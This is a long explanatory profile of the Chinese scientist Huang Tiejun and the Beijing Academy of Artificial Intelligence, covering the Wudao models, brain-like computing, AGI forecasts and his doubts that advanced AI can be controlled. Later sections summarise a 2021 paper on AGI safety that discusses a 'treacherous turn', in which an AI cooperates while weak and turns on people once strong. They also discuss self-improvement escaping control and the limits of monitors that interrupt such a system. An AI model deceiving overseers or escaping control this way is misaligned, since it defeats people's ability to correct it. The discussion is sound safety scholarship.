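# Huang Tiejun on AGI, AI Red Lines and the Role of BAAI in Chinese AI Safety

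## Huang Tiejun and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军, born in November 1970) is a Chinese computer scientist, a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, in Chinese 智源研究院). BAAI is a nonprofit research institute that government bodies in Beijing set up in 2018, and it built some of China's first large AI models. Huang has written about machines that might surpass people since 2015, and in March 2024 he signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. He also doubts that people will stay in control. In June 2026, according to a reporter's paraphrase in the Economic Observer, he said that AI is a black box and that humans can neither control it nor guarantee that it will only do them good (任, 2026, *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系*).

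A large model is a machine-learning system, usually a deep neural network, with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers (parameters), which finds patterns on its own in huge amounts of raw data. *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (陈 and 董, 2025), a study of competition law, gives a similar definition. Alignment means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what people intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the wide range of tasks people can. Huang sometimes discusses a stricter definition that also requires self-awareness. He told the Chinese outlet The Intellectual in 2026 that AGI in the looser sense already exists, and that AGI in the stricter sense either does not exist or remains an open question. The interview is available in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*.

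### Career and offices

Huang came to AI through work on images. According to his laboratory biography, Peking University's *Tiejun Huang*, he studied computing and then industrial automation in Wuhan, and earned a doctorate in pattern recognition at what is now Huazhong University of Science and Technology in 1998. He then held a postdoctoral post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An older profile, Peking University's *HUANG Tiejun*, describes his main research as image recognition and video coding, the compression of video for storage and transmission. The laboratory biography lists visual information processing and brain-inspired intelligence, meaning machines whose design borrows from the nervous system. In 2017 he was the first-ranked winner of a second prize in the National Technological Invention Award. Language models were not his specialty, though the press has treated him as the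 father of China's first ones.

Huang has held two offices at BAAI, which English sources confuse. The 院长, translated as dean, president or director, heads the institute, while the 理事长, or chairman, heads the board. Huang, then head of computer science at Peking University, became the first president when BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, according to *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018). The founding chairman was Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. Zhang presided as chairman over the opening of the first BAAI Conference, the institute's annual meeting, in October 2019, according to 环球网's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019), and was still speaking as chairman in June 2021.

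Wang Zhongyuan, who had worked at Microsoft Research Asia, Facebook, Meituan and Kuaishou, succeeded Huang as president in 2024. LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)* dates the appointment to February, but it is an unsigned online directory and so weak evidence for the month. The handover itself is well established, since Huang presided as chairman at the June 2024 conference and Wang gave the annual report as president (Synced, 2024). Huang therefore ran BAAI from its founding until early 2024, a period that covers the institute's first five years of work, and has chaired it since June 2024 at the latest. Wang has led its more recent projects.

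Huang has also held a national advisory post. In March 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology formed an expert committee on AI governance to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists him as one of the committee's seven members in June 2019, when Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was its chair. The list does not show whether he still serves.

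### What BAAI is for

BAAI is a nonprofit, but it is closely tied to the state. The science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended its opening. According to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), the city's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian, the university district, set it up with the science ministry's support to help implement a municipal AI plan that has the same Chinese name. Its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. In Deng's account, the city and district governments direct the institute as well as support it, as they do two sister institutes for brain research and quantum information.

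Much of BAAI's early money went to individual scientists. In April 2019, it announced that it would support 100 scientists a year until 2021, giving each more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) annually, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). If all the places were filled, that would be at least 50 million yuan a year. By November 2021, the institute also had more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers, alongside 94 part-time "BAAI scholars", according to Beijing Daily, which reported that it aimed to be among the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade.

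That full-time team is part of Huang's argument for why an institute like BAAI should exist. In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, he said that a professor can explore theory alone, but a complete system needs engineers, money and time. A university group might spend a year raising the funds, and by then the technology may have moved on. Companies have the money, but they hesitate to spend heavily on a method that is still closer to a belief than to a proven solution. BAAI sits between the two, with what he called "relatively stable funding and teams". Once it has shown that a method works, companies invest far more. A year earlier, he had told the Beijing News that the task was "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", in the English wording of Peking University's summary of the interview, *Huang Tiejun* (2025).

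Huang's formula is a fair description of BAAI's niche, but it oversimplifies the history a little, because some enterprises were evidently less reluctant than it implies. OpenAI, which set the direction with its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, had funding from Microsoft. Chinese firms were also building large models. GovAI points to Huawei's PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, and Inspur's Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion.

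### Wudao

BAAI turned to large models in 2020, when few people in China outside the field had heard of them. 任 writes that the institute under Huang put most of its effort and money into them. Huang does not claim the idea was original. He said in June 2026 that experts in China and abroad were already making progress and that the underlying methods went back decades, but that it took resolve to commit real money (真金白银). He thought BAAI was lucky to have done the right thing at the right time. His remarks appear in *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (贾, 2026), a China Youth Daily report of a public conversation between Huang and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

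The result was Wudao (悟道), a name that the state-run Global Times glossed as an understanding of natural laws. Version 1.0 came out in March 2021 and consisted of four separate models, whose sizes Synced (2021) reported for all but the last:

- Wen Yuan, a language model for Chinese and English, had 2.6 billion parameters.
- Wen Lan, which linked pictures with text, had 1 billion, and its training data were 50 million image-text pairs.
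- Wen Hui, meant for reasoning and for generating poems and pictures, had 11.3 billion.
- Wen Su predicted the structure of proteins and other biological molecules.

BAAI presented Wudao 1.0 as China's first home-grown "super-scale" model system. It was modest in size for its time. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about fifteen times as many as Wudao 1.0's largest model, though BAAI reported that Wen Yuan performed comparably to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese language tasks.

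Version 2.0 followed on 1 June 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and more than the previous record of 1.6 trillion, held by Google's Switch Transformer. Global Times reported the record in *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021). Wudao 2.0 was built with FastMoE, BAAI's software for training "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each piece of input passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every word. Wudao 2.0 therefore needed much less computation per parameter to run, and having ten times as many parameters did not imply ten times the ability. BAAI's later BaGuaLu, also a mixture-of-experts model, had 14.5 trillion parameters by GovAI's count, but few people remember it.

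Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's academic vice-president, led the work, with more than 100 scientists from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang's role was to commit the institute to it as president. At the launch of version 2.0, Zhang Hongjiang made the public case for AGI. He said that large models combined with immense computing power offered a plausible road to it, and likened such a model to a power plant that turns data into intelligence for everyone else to use.

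Wudao's researchers have had a more lasting influence than its models. Tang and his team created Zhipu, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. Yang Zhilin, another Wudao scientist, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. 任 names two more founders who came through BAAI, Liu Zhiyuan, co-founder of ModelBest, and Zhu Jun, founder of Shengshu, but does not say that they worked on Wudao. Chinese journalists therefore call BAAI the "Whampoa Academy" of Chinese AI, after the military school that trained a generation of commanders in the 1920s. The name somewhat overstates BAAI's role. Synced listed Zhipu among the firms discussing uses for the models when Wudao 1.0 appeared, so the company already existed by then. Huang himself calls incubating companies a by-product.

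### Open models and the "hundred-model war"

BAAI gives most of its work away. In June 2023 it released Wudao 3.0, a series that included the Aquila language models, under a licence that allowed commercial use. BAAI described Aquila as the first open-source language model to both allow commercial use and comply with Chinese data requirements. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) was sceptical about the compliance and noted that the training data stayed closed, so outsiders could download and adapt the finished model but not rebuild it. BAAI released more work in June 2024, including new versions of the BGE models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning.

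Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools*, reported more than 47 million downloads of BAAI's models, compared with 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison is uneven because Llama 3 was about two months old, while the BAAI figure covered all of the institute's models. By March 2025, BAAI reported about 200 models and over 600 million downloads. Such totals include repeat and automated downloads, so they show that developers use BAAI's tools but not how many do.

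The occasion for that last count was BAAI's addition to the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a register of organisations subject to trade restrictions. The listing could limit the institute's access to American technology. In a protest quoted in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), BAAI called AI "a shared resource for humanity" and pointed to its public research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety.

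Chinese companies, meanwhile, were training many similar models, and after OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 the rush became known as the "hundred-model war" (百模大战). Colville's *Hundred Model War* explains that the name reminds some readers of the Hundred Regiments Offensive of the 1940s. China had released 79 models with more than a billion parameters by 28 May 2023, according to a survey cited by 林 (2023), and 238 models by October, according to Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu. The South China Morning Post quoted Li in November 2023 as calling the repeated launches "a huge waste of resources". Li had a commercial interest in saying so, since Baidu sold its own large model, but in 2025 陈 and 董 still found low-level competition in the market for general models.

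This criticism was Li's, not Huang's. Huang's comments on duplication concern what BAAI ought to build. In the interview summarised in May 2025, he asked who would take Beijing seriously as a centre of innovation if its researchers "just do what others have done". In June 2026 a Beijing News video report, 新京报's *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026), similarly said that the institute leaves proven methods to companies and has moved on from language models to world models, which predict how physical surroundings will change. Huang told reporters that month that research institutes seek original methods even when these bring no immediate gain in performance, whereas companies focus on results. The remark is in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), whose editors tidied his wording.

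Originality of this sort is harder to pursue where computing power is short. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) uses "compute scarcity" for limited access to leading chips, including those needed for safety evaluation as well as training. In the conversation that 贾 reported, Wang Jian compared the cost of a failed five-month training run to that of blowing up a rocket. Huang took the view that innovation, unlike homework, does not have to come out right, and that one must decide when the time comes. He seems to mind failed experiments much less than copies of successful ones.

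### The 2019 Beijing AI Principles

BAAI's concern with the risks of advanced AI predates Wudao. On 25 May 2019, six months after its founding, it led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, fifteen short principles for the research, use and governance of AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. Peking University, Tsinghua and several other bodies endorsed the text the same day.

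Most of the Beijing AI Principles resemble other ethics codes of those years, covering fairness, privacy and informed consent, but two address control and long-term risk. "Control Risks" calls for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. "Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in future. The document also calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". It was unusual for a Chinese institution to mention superintelligence in 2019. But the principles do not prohibit any particular capability or include a test for whether a developer has broken them.

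Huang was BAAI's president when the institute put its name to the document. The published text credits Zeng with the drafting and does not mention Huang.

Huang's connection to the document that followed on 17 June is better established. The ministry's expert committee, whose members included Huang and Zeng, issued eight governance principles for the whole country. In New America's translation, the principles require AI to be "secure/safe and controllable" and call for continued research into risks from "increasingly advanced AI". They do not mention AGI or superintelligence. Huang thus shared formal responsibility for making controllability a national principle, seven years before he told an audience in Beijing that control was unrealistic.

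## How Huang expects general intelligence to be built, and when

Huang's ideas about building general intelligence predate BAAI and began with the brain rather than language. In 2015 he published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to the English summary in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental barrier to making one, whether by approximating the brain physically or virtually. He argued that such a machine would go beyond the human level because electronic devices can outperform living tissue, and machines can run without rest, work together in any number and repeatedly improve themselves. He thought that, because technology was advancing exponentially, people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

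### Copying the brain before understanding it

Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) made the engineering case in more detail in *Brain-like Machine*, a Chinese-language review. They argued that engineers should copy the brain's structure first, then train the copy until it does what a brain does, and leave understanding for last. Copying comes first because the brain is complicated but finite, with about 100 billion neurons that each connect to thousands of others. They wrote that the common view, that one must understand intelligence before making it, has things backwards (本末倒置) because it puts off a hard problem until a harder one is solved. They cited deep learning as a precedent, since engineers know exactly how a deep network is laid out and it works well, though nobody can fully explain why.

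The plan depends on a map of the brain, which Huang and his co-authors expected within about 20 years. They pointed to a report from January 2019 that researchers had imaged a whole fruit-fly brain in three days. A fly has somewhat more than 100,000 neurons, so imaging a human brain at the same speed per neuron would take thousands of years. Imaging is also only the first step towards a wiring diagram, so the forecast could hold only if the work became enormously faster.

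The argument also does not explain how an engineer copying a structure should decide which details matter. The review describes several mathematical models of a neuron, from the simple to the very elaborate. It expresses the hope that brain-like behaviour will appear once the copy is accurate to within "a certain range" (一定范围), but does not specify the range. Choosing a level of detail means guessing what produces intelligence, so some of the understanding that Huang wanted to postpone is needed at the start.

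Huang and his co-authors thought ordinary computers were the wrong machines for building general intelligence, and called neural networks in software a stopgap (权宜之计). Unlike brains, ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart. They estimated that simulating a human brain in real time, even with simplified neurons, would take about 100 supercomputers as powerful as China's Sunway TaihuLight. Communication is also difficult, because each neuron sends pulses to thousands of others, while supercomputers are best at moving large blocks of data from one point to another.

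They wrote most about SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester that avoids this problem by using 1,036,800 small processors. When a simulated neuron fires, SpiNNaker sends out a tiny packet with the sender's address but no destination. Each router on the way looks up that address in a table, copies the packet wherever the path branches and passes it on. In theory, the whole machine can simulate between 1 billion and 10 billion simple neurons in real time, at most a tenth of the number in a human brain.

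In the review, Huang and colleagues also raised the possibility that a brain-like machine could do things that no ordinary computer can, but they left the question open. Their example is the endless binary fraction 0.1111…, which equals 1. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, treats the two as different numbers, and in their view it cannot discover that they are equal, whereas people invented the concept of a limit. This is unconvincing, since a program that manipulates symbols instead of digits can prove the equality in a few lines. A better argument was their appeal to a proof by the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass that networks of pulsing neurons can imitate any Turing machine. Maass thought that these networks could also go further, because the timing of a pulse can be any real number. But neurons are noisy, as Huang and colleagues explain at length, and noise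 limits how precisely any circuit can store a time.

BAAI has since developed a simulation of the heart with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital. Huang told reporters in June 2026 that it is detailed enough to include the interactions between muscle cells. He said that surgeons there already use it during operations, according to 智东西. This shows that a detailed copy of an organ can be useful, but it is weak support for the superbrain, because a copied brain would have to think, while a heart model only has to predict what a real heart will do.

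### A camera that works like a retina

In his own laboratory work, Huang applied the same method to the eye. Between 2015 and 2018 a Peking University team modelled the nerve cells and circuits at the centre of the primate retina and then built a chip that imitates them. Like a retina, the chip produces a stream of pulses, or spikes, instead of a series of pictures.

The simplest model of a spiking neuron is called "integrate-and-fire", and the review gives its equation:

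τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the cell's resistance and τ a constant that sets how fast the voltage changes. The current raises the voltage, while the first term on the right pulls it back towards rest, like a leak. When u passes a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage drops to a lower value.

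A camera pixel can follow the same rule with light as its input. In the simplest version there is no leak, so even dim light eventually fills the pixel to the threshold. The brightness is then the threshold divided by the time between two spikes. Suppose a pixel fires after collecting 1,000 units of light. If 25 microseconds pass between spikes, it is receiving 40 units per microsecond. If 250 microseconds pass, it is receiving 4, so that spot is a tenth as bright. A computer reconstructs the picture at any instant by doing this calculation for every pixel, using the interval that contains that instant.

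Each pixel on the Peking University chip can fire 40,000 times a second, while a primate retina averages no more than a few dozen spikes a second. Huang and colleagues reported that the chip can read writing on a fast-spinning blade. A video camera that takes 30 pictures a second may collect light for up to 33 milliseconds per picture, long enough for the blade to blur. A bright pixel on the chip could fire about 1,300 times in that time.

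Huang returned to the comparison in June 2026, but by then he cared more about efficiency than speed. He said robots should not process 30 images of a million pixels each every second, because that is wasteful and still not sensitive enough. That is 30 million pixel readings a second, most of them of things that have not changed. By his account, a person in the dark can notice a single photon, and the flash should set off one neuron and then a chain of reactions in the brain, rather than a calculation over the whole scene.

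The spiking pixel does not achieve this by itself, because it fires whenever light falls on it. A bright, motionless wall would produce a constant stream of spikes, and at 40,000 a second that could be more data than ordinary video. The reduction in data Huang wants depends on a further step that selects what matters. He acknowledged that work of this kind has barely begun, because developers are still training on whatever pictures and video they can get.

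### From the brain to the next token

By 2026 Huang had gradually changed his mind about which structure to build on. In a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI, he and six co-authors wrote that AGI should be based on "meta-learning", or learning how to learn. Logogram found the paper conceptually confused, and pointed out that a system based on meta-learning would by definition learn to learn. In a spring 2026 interview with The Intellectual, translated by Geopolitechs, Huang instead said that the path to AGI is next-token prediction with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

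A token is a unit of data such as a word or part of a word. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts its parameters, written w below, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(w) = −Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The sum runs over every position t in the training data, and p_w is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a position adds about 0.7 to the total if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The total therefore rises sharply when the model is confidently wrong, and the model can lower it only by learning regularities in the data.

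Huang thinks every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, so this simple exercise is enough. An animal draws on experience when it decides whether to flee. To predict well, a model also has to connect things that are far apart. Huang's example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel whose clues lie dozens of chapters apart. The Transformer adds this ability. Earlier methods gave each word one fixed position in a mathematical space, so it had roughly the same meaning in every sentence. A Transformer instead computes how each token relates to the others around it.

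Huang's philosophy has changed less than his choice of machine. He still insists that people can build intelligence before they understand it, just as aeroplanes flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics. He also still uses the biologists' maxim that structure determines function, but the structure is now the Transformer, and data replaces the environment that shapes a living brain. He said that he used to believe theory had to come first and eventually "liberated" himself from that belief. He must have done so by 2019, when the review made the same argument for brain-like hardware. Since then he has given up the idea that general intelligence needs a close copy of the brain. The Transformer is a simplified network running on conventional chips, the kind of system he had called a stopgap.

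### Emu3 and the case for a single method

Next-token prediction began with text, and BAAI is betting that it will work for every kind of data. Engineers must first turn that data into tokens. A common technique for pictures is to compress each small patch into a code, then replace the code with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed list of visual patterns. Video can be handled in a similar way across successive frames. Engineers can turn a robot's movements into tokens by dividing each range of motion into numbered steps. A training sequence can then contain a written instruction, what the robot's camera saw and what its arm did, so that predicting the next token amounts to choosing the next movement.

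BAAI tested the idea with Emu3. It finished the first version in 2024 and published the work in Nature in February 2026. Huang said that Emu3 matches flagship models at both interpreting and generating images and video, using next-token prediction alone. BAAI then adapted it to control a robot and ran it on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm has to carry out several instructions in a row. Huang said, in translation, that it performed "just as well as models specifically designed for robotics".

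Matching specialised systems is good evidence that one method can handle several kinds of data. It does not support Huang's stronger claim that this method is "the only universal path", because other general methods might work too. He also said that the approach needs no task-specific patches, which is a slight overstatement, since someone still has to design a way to turn each new kind of data into tokens. Elsewhere in the interview he was more careful, and called the extension to all data a belief that BAAI must keep testing.

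The main rival for pictures and video is diffusion. A diffusion model learns to produce an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. Huang grants that the results look excellent, but he objects that the method concentrates on appearance and not on how the objects in a scene relate to each other. He also says it cannot capture the much denser web of relations in language. That claim is too strong, and he offered no experiment to support it. In May 2025, Google DeepMind demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that writes text and code by diffusion. The narrower claim that next-token prediction has the better record across different kinds of data is easier to defend.

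### Scaling and world models

Huang argues that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add parameters, data and computing power, will hold indefinitely because the world is infinitely complex. Many researchers have argued that these laws are reaching their limit, but Huang replies that only language data has run out. Models have been trained on very little data about whether a wall is concrete or glass, or about how molecules interact, and he would also train them on scientific measurements. As evidence, he cites Emu3.5, released in 2025, which he said began to predict physical events and their causes as BAAI made it larger.

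The conclusion does not follow, because even if there is always more to measure, each extra measurement may improve a model too little to justify its cost. Huang himself told reporters in June that collecting data by having people operate robots remotely is too expensive to be realistic. He would rather gather it as people go about their lives, through smart glasses and earphones, and eventually through brain-computer interfaces. He also suggests letting two table-tennis robots play each other, which costs only electricity, and later sending them to sports halls as practice partners, where they might earn money. He thinks fixed datasets are no longer enough and that machines must learn from live interaction, as people do.

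The goal of all this is a world model, which Huang also calls a subjective, internal model of the world. He contrasts it with the "vision-language-action" (VLA) systems that many robotics companies use. In June he described a VLA system as three separate models joined together, and a world model as a single model that perceives, decides and acts. He said companies are right to use VLA for well-defined jobs such as moving goods, but BAAI wants a robot that can cope anywhere. But in the spring he had said that BAAI turned Emu3 into a VLA model for the CALVIN test. That model handled vision, language and action in a single network, so by his June definition it has the architecture of a world model.

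### The forecasts side by side

Huang has made predictions about advanced AI for more than a decade, and they do not all concern the same thing.

| When | What Huang expected | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People will know whether machines can surpass them | 2025 | Logogram's paraphrase |
| 2015 | AGI on analogue hardware | About 2045 | Logogram's paraphrase |
| 2019 | A machine built much like a brain that far outperforms it | About 20 years, so around 2039 | Huang and colleagues, co-written |
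| 2024 | AI that perceives as people do, can do anything they can and is far faster | 20 years, so about 2044 | Translated quotation in Logogram |
| Spring 2026 | AGI, in the sense of a system that can do a wide variety of tasks | Already here "to a certain extent" | Interview translated by Geopolitechs |
| June 2026 | Robots that match people at everyday physical work | Two to three years, so 2028 or 2029 | Press session edited by 智东西 |

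The 18-year gap between Huang's 2024 and spring 2026 forecasts for AGI comes mostly from a change in definition. In 2024 he meant an AI that could do everything people do, including perception, at far greater speed. In 2026 he asked for a wide variety of tasks, and supported his answer by saying that current models are more capable than many humans. A model that writes well but cannot clear a table could meet the 2026 definition but not the 2024 one. Huang had already said in 2023, before he made the 20-year forecast, that language models have more general knowledge than any individual, so the gap does not come from his being newly impressed by how much they know.

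The stricter definition also requires self-awareness, which the 2024 forecast does not mention and for which Huang gave no date in 2026. He similarly applies a stricter and a looser standard to scientific research. He said in June that no discovery will be entirely AI's own until AI is self-aware, because until then a person has to decide that a problem is worth solving. By the looser standard, AI can be credited with solving a problem that a person has posed, and he expects this to become routine.

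Huang's view has partly changed, however. In 2019 he expected brain-like machines to provide the physical platform for AGI, and he now thinks ordinary computers have produced a version of it without them. This makes his 2015 prediction about 2025 hard to judge. If surpassing people means outdoing many of them at many tasks, he can say that such machines arrived roughly on time, though they weren't built by copying a brain. If it means outdoing people at everything, his own 2024 forecast put that almost two decades after 2025.

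The robot forecast is also a real change, since it puts ordinary physical competence about 15 years ahead of the full human range he described in 2024. Huang's wording was more cautious than 智东西's introduction, which said robots were expected (有望) to reach the human level in everyday work. In the edited transcript, he called this very difficult and said only that it was possible (有可能). He meant the practical common sense of someone who does physical work, not the abilities of a scientist. He expected a world model covering everything from molecules to human society to take much longer, and he said that the development of a general robot brain has no end point.

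## Why Huang doubts that advanced AI can be controlled, and what he proposes

In 2015 Huang was hopeful about machines that surpass people. According to Logogram, his superbrain article looked forward to a machine less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, which would help people overcome their physical limits and join a grander course of evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic and wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He closed with a Classical Chinese rendering of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty there to do. He quoted the same line at the BAAI Conference in June 2026, according to 环球网's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), but ended that talk with a scale of dangers that includes the possibility that people may become a lesser species.

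### How control could fail

Huang's argument, pieced together from remarks over several years, starts with AI's speed and range. In Logogram's translation, he said that "the scary thing about AI" is that it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. Speed and range alone do not make AI uncontrollable. A pocket calculator is also much faster than its owner, but it causes no alarm because its designers know exactly what it will do.

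In the spring 2026 interview translated by Geopolitechs, Huang said that the designers of older AI controlled every piece of its logic "almost like gods", whereas what happens inside models trained on data remains unclear. He added that any finite measurement gives only a "small window" into intelligence. He was talking about benchmarks of ability, but safety tests have the same weakness, since they cover a limited number of situations and different ones will arise when a model is in use.

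The argument also depends on machines acting on their own, by choosing their own goals or redesigning themselves. In 2021 Huang and his co-authors linked this autonomy to consciousness. He has since used a scale, first presented at the 2024 BAAI Conference, that separates the two. The table follows 环球网's paraphrase of his 2026 talk.

| Level | What AI can do | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
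| 0 (past) | Thinks less well than people | They may misuse it, by accident or on purpose |
| 1 (now) | Thinks better than people | They can "lie flat" (躺平), meaning give up striving, or trust it rationally |
| 2 (about 2035) | Surpasses people physically | They can no longer physically control it |
| 3 | Becomes conscious by combining perception and thought | "The rise of the machines" |
| 4 | Becomes self-aware | They may become a lesser species |
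| 5 | Leaves human knowledge and the brain's design behind | AGI may explore the universe alone |

On this scale, people lose physical control one level before machines become conscious. This makes the argument stronger than the 2021 version, because it no longer depends on whether a machine can have experiences, which nobody knows how to settle. But the scale does not explain why superior strength should end human control. Cranes and aircraft are stronger than their operators and still remain under their control. Level 2 is dangerous only if the machine might also resist, and the rest of the argument has to give reasons to expect that.

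### The 2021 paper on AGI safety

Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) made the case at greater length in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the paper that recommended basing AGI on meta-learning. Huang was the sixth of seven authors, so not every sentence is necessarily his, but the paper's account of how AGI might be built relies on his earlier work. The paper came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI safety and appeared on 1 June 2021, the day BAAI launched Wudao 2.0.

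The paper traces the danger to opaque models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. Its example of opacity is a machine that diagnoses patients. Doctors can measure how often it is right, but they cannot fully trust any particular diagnosis if they do not know which factors it considered. The section on unreliability covers hackers and ordinary engineering failures, such as a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for its hardware.

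The section on consciousness is mostly about self-improvement. People can control the first version of an AGI well, but it might then write the rules for its own development, and do so more efficiently than they could. Each version would help to build the next, until the system was far beyond human understanding. This reasoning doesn't require consciousness, because a program that is good at writing better programs could escape control without being conscious. The section also raises the question of whether a conscious AGI would be a legal subject or a piece of property, but doesn't answer it.

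Liu and colleagues assess these risks by looking at a system's ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human skills as a landscape and computers as a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. On motivation, they argue that a weak AI is not a concern because people can control it, but that a conscious AI that outperforms people at everything might stop obeying. They call this the "treacherous turn", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in his book *Superintelligence* for when an AI cooperates while it is weak, then turns on people once it is strong.

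In discussing behaviour, the paper compares people to an employer who depends on an agent. An AGI can change its strategy as it learns, so good conduct during early testing is poor evidence of how it will act later. This is the paper's best point, and it applies to almost any safety test. The abstract calls the whole scheme an assessment system, but the scheme includes no measurements or thresholds, so two assessors could use it on the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

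The countermeasures for the research stage are to make models interpretable, restrict an AGI's basic values and standardise how developers design, train and secure their systems. The authors imagine a "value network" that guides an "action network". They concede that the value network would be too complex to restrict directly, so they would write explicit rules for the actions instead. A monitor would also watch the system over time and interrupt it when its behaviour departed from acceptable values. This avoids relying on early tests to predict later behaviour, but the monitor would have to recognise a harmful action before the harm was done, in a system more capable than its designers.

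At the application stage, Liu and colleagues would guard against deepfakes, design faults and malicious third-party components, and would try to give AGI the right motives. They take four ways of doing this from Bostrom:

- Direct specification means writing down the goal or the rules. An AI told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles.
- Domesticity means shaping an AI's motives so that it keeps its own behaviour within set limits.
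- Augmentation means starting with an agent whose motives are acceptable and making it more intelligent, though its motives may not survive the change.
- Indirect normativity means giving the AI a procedure for working out what the standards should be.

The paper ends by warning that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic and calling for the design of a controlled one. It also says that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's case for meta-learning, which is that it lets a system acquire new knowledge automatically.

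### How well the criticism holds up

Logogram calls the paper meandering and finds the passage on meta-learning especially confused. The paper suggests that meta-learning research could make models easier to interpret. Logogram replies that one shared learning mechanism might be easier to study than many specialised ones, but might also be more abstract and therefore harder. This criticism is sound, because the paper gives no reason to expect the better outcome. Logogram is less fair in calling the passage circular. In the original sentence, research into simulating human learning should help AGI "learn to learn", which is a vague claim but not a tautology.

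The newsletter also objects that the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" for giving AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that only whole-brain emulation would work. The authors probably condensed Bostrom's list of methods too much rather than contradicting themselves. The paper follows his book closely here, and the second paragraph is about reproducing the way people come to have their values, which Bostrom treats as a separate method. A more serious problem is that an evolutionary algorithm generates candidates at random, scores them and keeps the best, so someone has to write the scoring function, and writing one that reliably recognises good values would already require solving most of the problem of giving AGI human values.

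Logogram's criticism of how the paper uses "consciousness" is the most damaging. The paper describes consciousness as what makes AGI uncontrollable, but elsewhere it calls for research to develop a consciousness like ours. Logogram suggests that the second passage may only mean the mental structure that lets people learn from a few examples. That may be right, but the paper never defines the word, so a reader cannot tell whether it favors building a conscious machine or preventing one.

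Huang has also moved away from the first countermeasure in the 2021 paper he co-wrote, which was to develop better theory and interpretable models as the foundation for safe AGI. By 2026 he was putting engineering and scale first and leaving theory for later. His comparison with early aeroplanes does not show that this order is safe, because an aeroplane does not redesign itself in flight. If opacity is one reason people cannot control AI, building ever larger models before understanding them makes the problem worse.

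### A pause, then stronger shields

Huang divides the risks of AI into sudden and gradual ones. According to Logogram, his example of a sudden risk is the first atomic bomb, which made people aware of the danger at once. His example of a gradual one is pollution from chemical fertiliser, which is hard to measure but can do a lot of damage, and he puts the flood of poor machine-written text in this group. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of risk need different kinds of warning. However, a treacherous turn fits neither description. It would be as sudden as a bomb, but its early signs would be even harder to read than those of pollution, so people might not see the danger clearly until it was too late to respond.

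In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Logogram names Huang as a signatory, which is notable because he headed an institute that was itself building large models. Signing also seems slightly inconsistent with his earlier views, since Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 article of his for the opinion that the evolution of intelligence cannot be halted. However, one can support a six-month pause while expecting development to resume afterward.

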